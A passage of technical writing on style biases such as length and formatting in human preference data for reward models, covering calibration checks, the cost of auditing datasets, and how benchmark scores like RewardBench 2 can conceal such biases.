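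A developer can preserve labellers' preference for a style without letting training exaggerate it. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large-scale preference modelling, finds that a model's predictions correlate more strongly with style than people's choices do, and concludes that the model relies too much on style. Some of this gap would appear even in a perfect model. If the longer answer wins 60% of pairs and nothing else affects the choice, a perfect model would predict the longer answer every time. A fairer check is whether the model's average probability for the longer answer is also about 60%. This check takes the labellers' actual preference as the target, whereas Zhao and colleagues' correction aims for no correlation with length.

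### Cost, correlation and benchmark scores

Characterising a dataset takes time and money, but most of the steps cost little compared with the data. Relabelling 1,500 pairs at an assumed $10 each would add 3% to the cost of the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes. The first three steps need no new labels, and Findeis and colleagues used a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, to search for biases. The effort and expense are harder to justify for a small team using a free dataset, and such a team might reasonably stop after counting features and fitting the regression.

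Correlations can mislead someone who wants to know why people chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, and that none proves what the labellers were thinking. But a reward model learns from correlations whatever their cause. The cause matters more when deciding what to change, because hiring different labellers will not help if the pattern comes from the answers being compared.

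Benchmark scores are a sensible final check on a trained model, but they don't replace examining the dataset before training, because an overall score can conceal a strong style bias. The uncorrected model in *Patterning in Practice* had the highest score on RewardBench 2, yet it was right on only 42% of the pairs in which style favoured the worse answer. Benchmarks can also contain style biases themselves. *UNMASK* found that length and formatting were mostly signs of the rejected response in one part of RewardBench 2, so a reward model could do well there simply by marking down long, formatted answers. Reporting results separately for pairs where style favours the better answer and pairs where it favours the worse one avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't show which training pairs caused a bias, so a developer who finds one would still have to examine the dataset.
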